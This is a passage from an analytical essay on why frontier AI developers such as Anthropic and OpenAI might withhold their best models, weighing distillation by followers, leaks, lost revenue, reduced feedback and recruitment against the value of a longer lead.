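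The practice has continued. *The great segmentation* (Tunguz) reports that Mythos 5 is available only through Project Glasswing. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models.

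Safety is the main reason the companies give for restricting access to a model, but they also have commercial reasons. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) lists three. Restricting access makes the model harder for rivals to distil. It also saves scarce compute, and Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Finally, it may steer customers towards the developer's own products, because companies such as Cursor can't build on the restricted model.

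Holding models back may delay followers only briefly. In the example, if distillation supplied 30 percent of the catch-up rate and nothing else changed, holding every model back for three months would lengthen the lead from three months to 3.9. Holding models back for longer than 4.3 months would not help further, because the follower would already be better than any model it could buy from the leader. If another company at the frontier kept selling its newest model, followers could distil that one instead.

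The Mythos case shows some of these limits. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 estimated its score on the Epoch index at 161 and projected in July that Chinese models would not reach that level until about March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. But Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had a similar ability to build cyberattacks after about five months. Anthropic had also begun selling Fable 5, which scored 160, by early July, so distillers soon had access to a teacher model that was almost as good.

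Restricted models can still leak. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* mentions reports that some people had used Mythos without authorisation. Staff can also take what they learned while building a secret model to another employer. And a company that announces a secret model's achievements gives competitors a target. In November, for example, Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. One of its mathematicians had found the proof with an unreleased version of Claude.

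The most obvious cost of withholding a product is lost revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute spending, which equals almost 12 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, so it could afford to delay a product, but it could hardly pay for all that compute without rapid growth.

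A company can withhold a model from general sale and still earn some income from it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that the two companies can sell to selected customers while restricting who uses a model's hacking skills. They can also keep improving and selling older models. In a discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, one participant doubted that companies could keep growing exponentially without releasing better models. The post's author replied that revenue from existing models might keep growing as more businesses adopted them, and that companies could show investors their best models in private. The author gave about a 10 percent chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale. Later public releases, including Fable 5.2, have ruled that out.

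As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has some freedom to accept lower profits. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), says this status requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests with its purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own and wants the whole industry to do so. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, but also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

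A developer that doesn't release its best model also gets less feedback. Employees can test it, but millions of customers will find more kinds of failure. Lambert thinks closed companies could gain an advantage over open-weight developers, potentially by training directly on user feedback. A leader that withheld its newest model from customers would lose part of that advantage.

Withholding its best model could help or hurt a company's recruitment. Researchers may want to join because only employees can use the model, and a result like the Riemann proof is a powerful advertisement. But outsiders would find it harder to judge who was ahead. In the example of a three-month delay, the follower would be 3.9 months behind the leader's best model but only 0.9 months behind its public one. Some customers and recruits might then choose the follower. Some employees might also leave if they disliked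 working on technology the public couldn't use.

### What a longer lead would be worth

The length of programming task that a model can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. If that pace continued, a leader three months ahead could complete tasks 1.7 times as long as its follower could. A lead of 4.3 months would raise this to 2.1 times, and one of 12 months to eight times. A 12-month lead would be a very large commercial advantage, and perhaps a military one in fields such as hacking. But the follower would still have capable models, time to respond, and any advantages it had in factories, weapons or energy.

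OpenAI briefly had a lead of about this size over Chinese developers after it released the full o1 in December 2024. DeepSeek closed most of the gap about five weeks later, and the lead did not prove decisive. A lead that lasted for years would give the leader many more chances to use it, but that would require keeping several channels closed while followers tried to reopen them.

Closing every channel to China might lengthen the United States' lead, but it wouldn't stop the leading American companies from keeping up with each other. Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart on Epoch's index in August 2026. They can hire each other's staff and buy from many of the same suppliers, and each has enough compute to test ideas that the other reveals.

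Automated AI research could change this result by speeding up the leader's progress enough to make even a short lead very valuable. *Model access for third-parties* quotes a projection in which the best AI of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, compared with 9-fold for the best AI of three months earlier.
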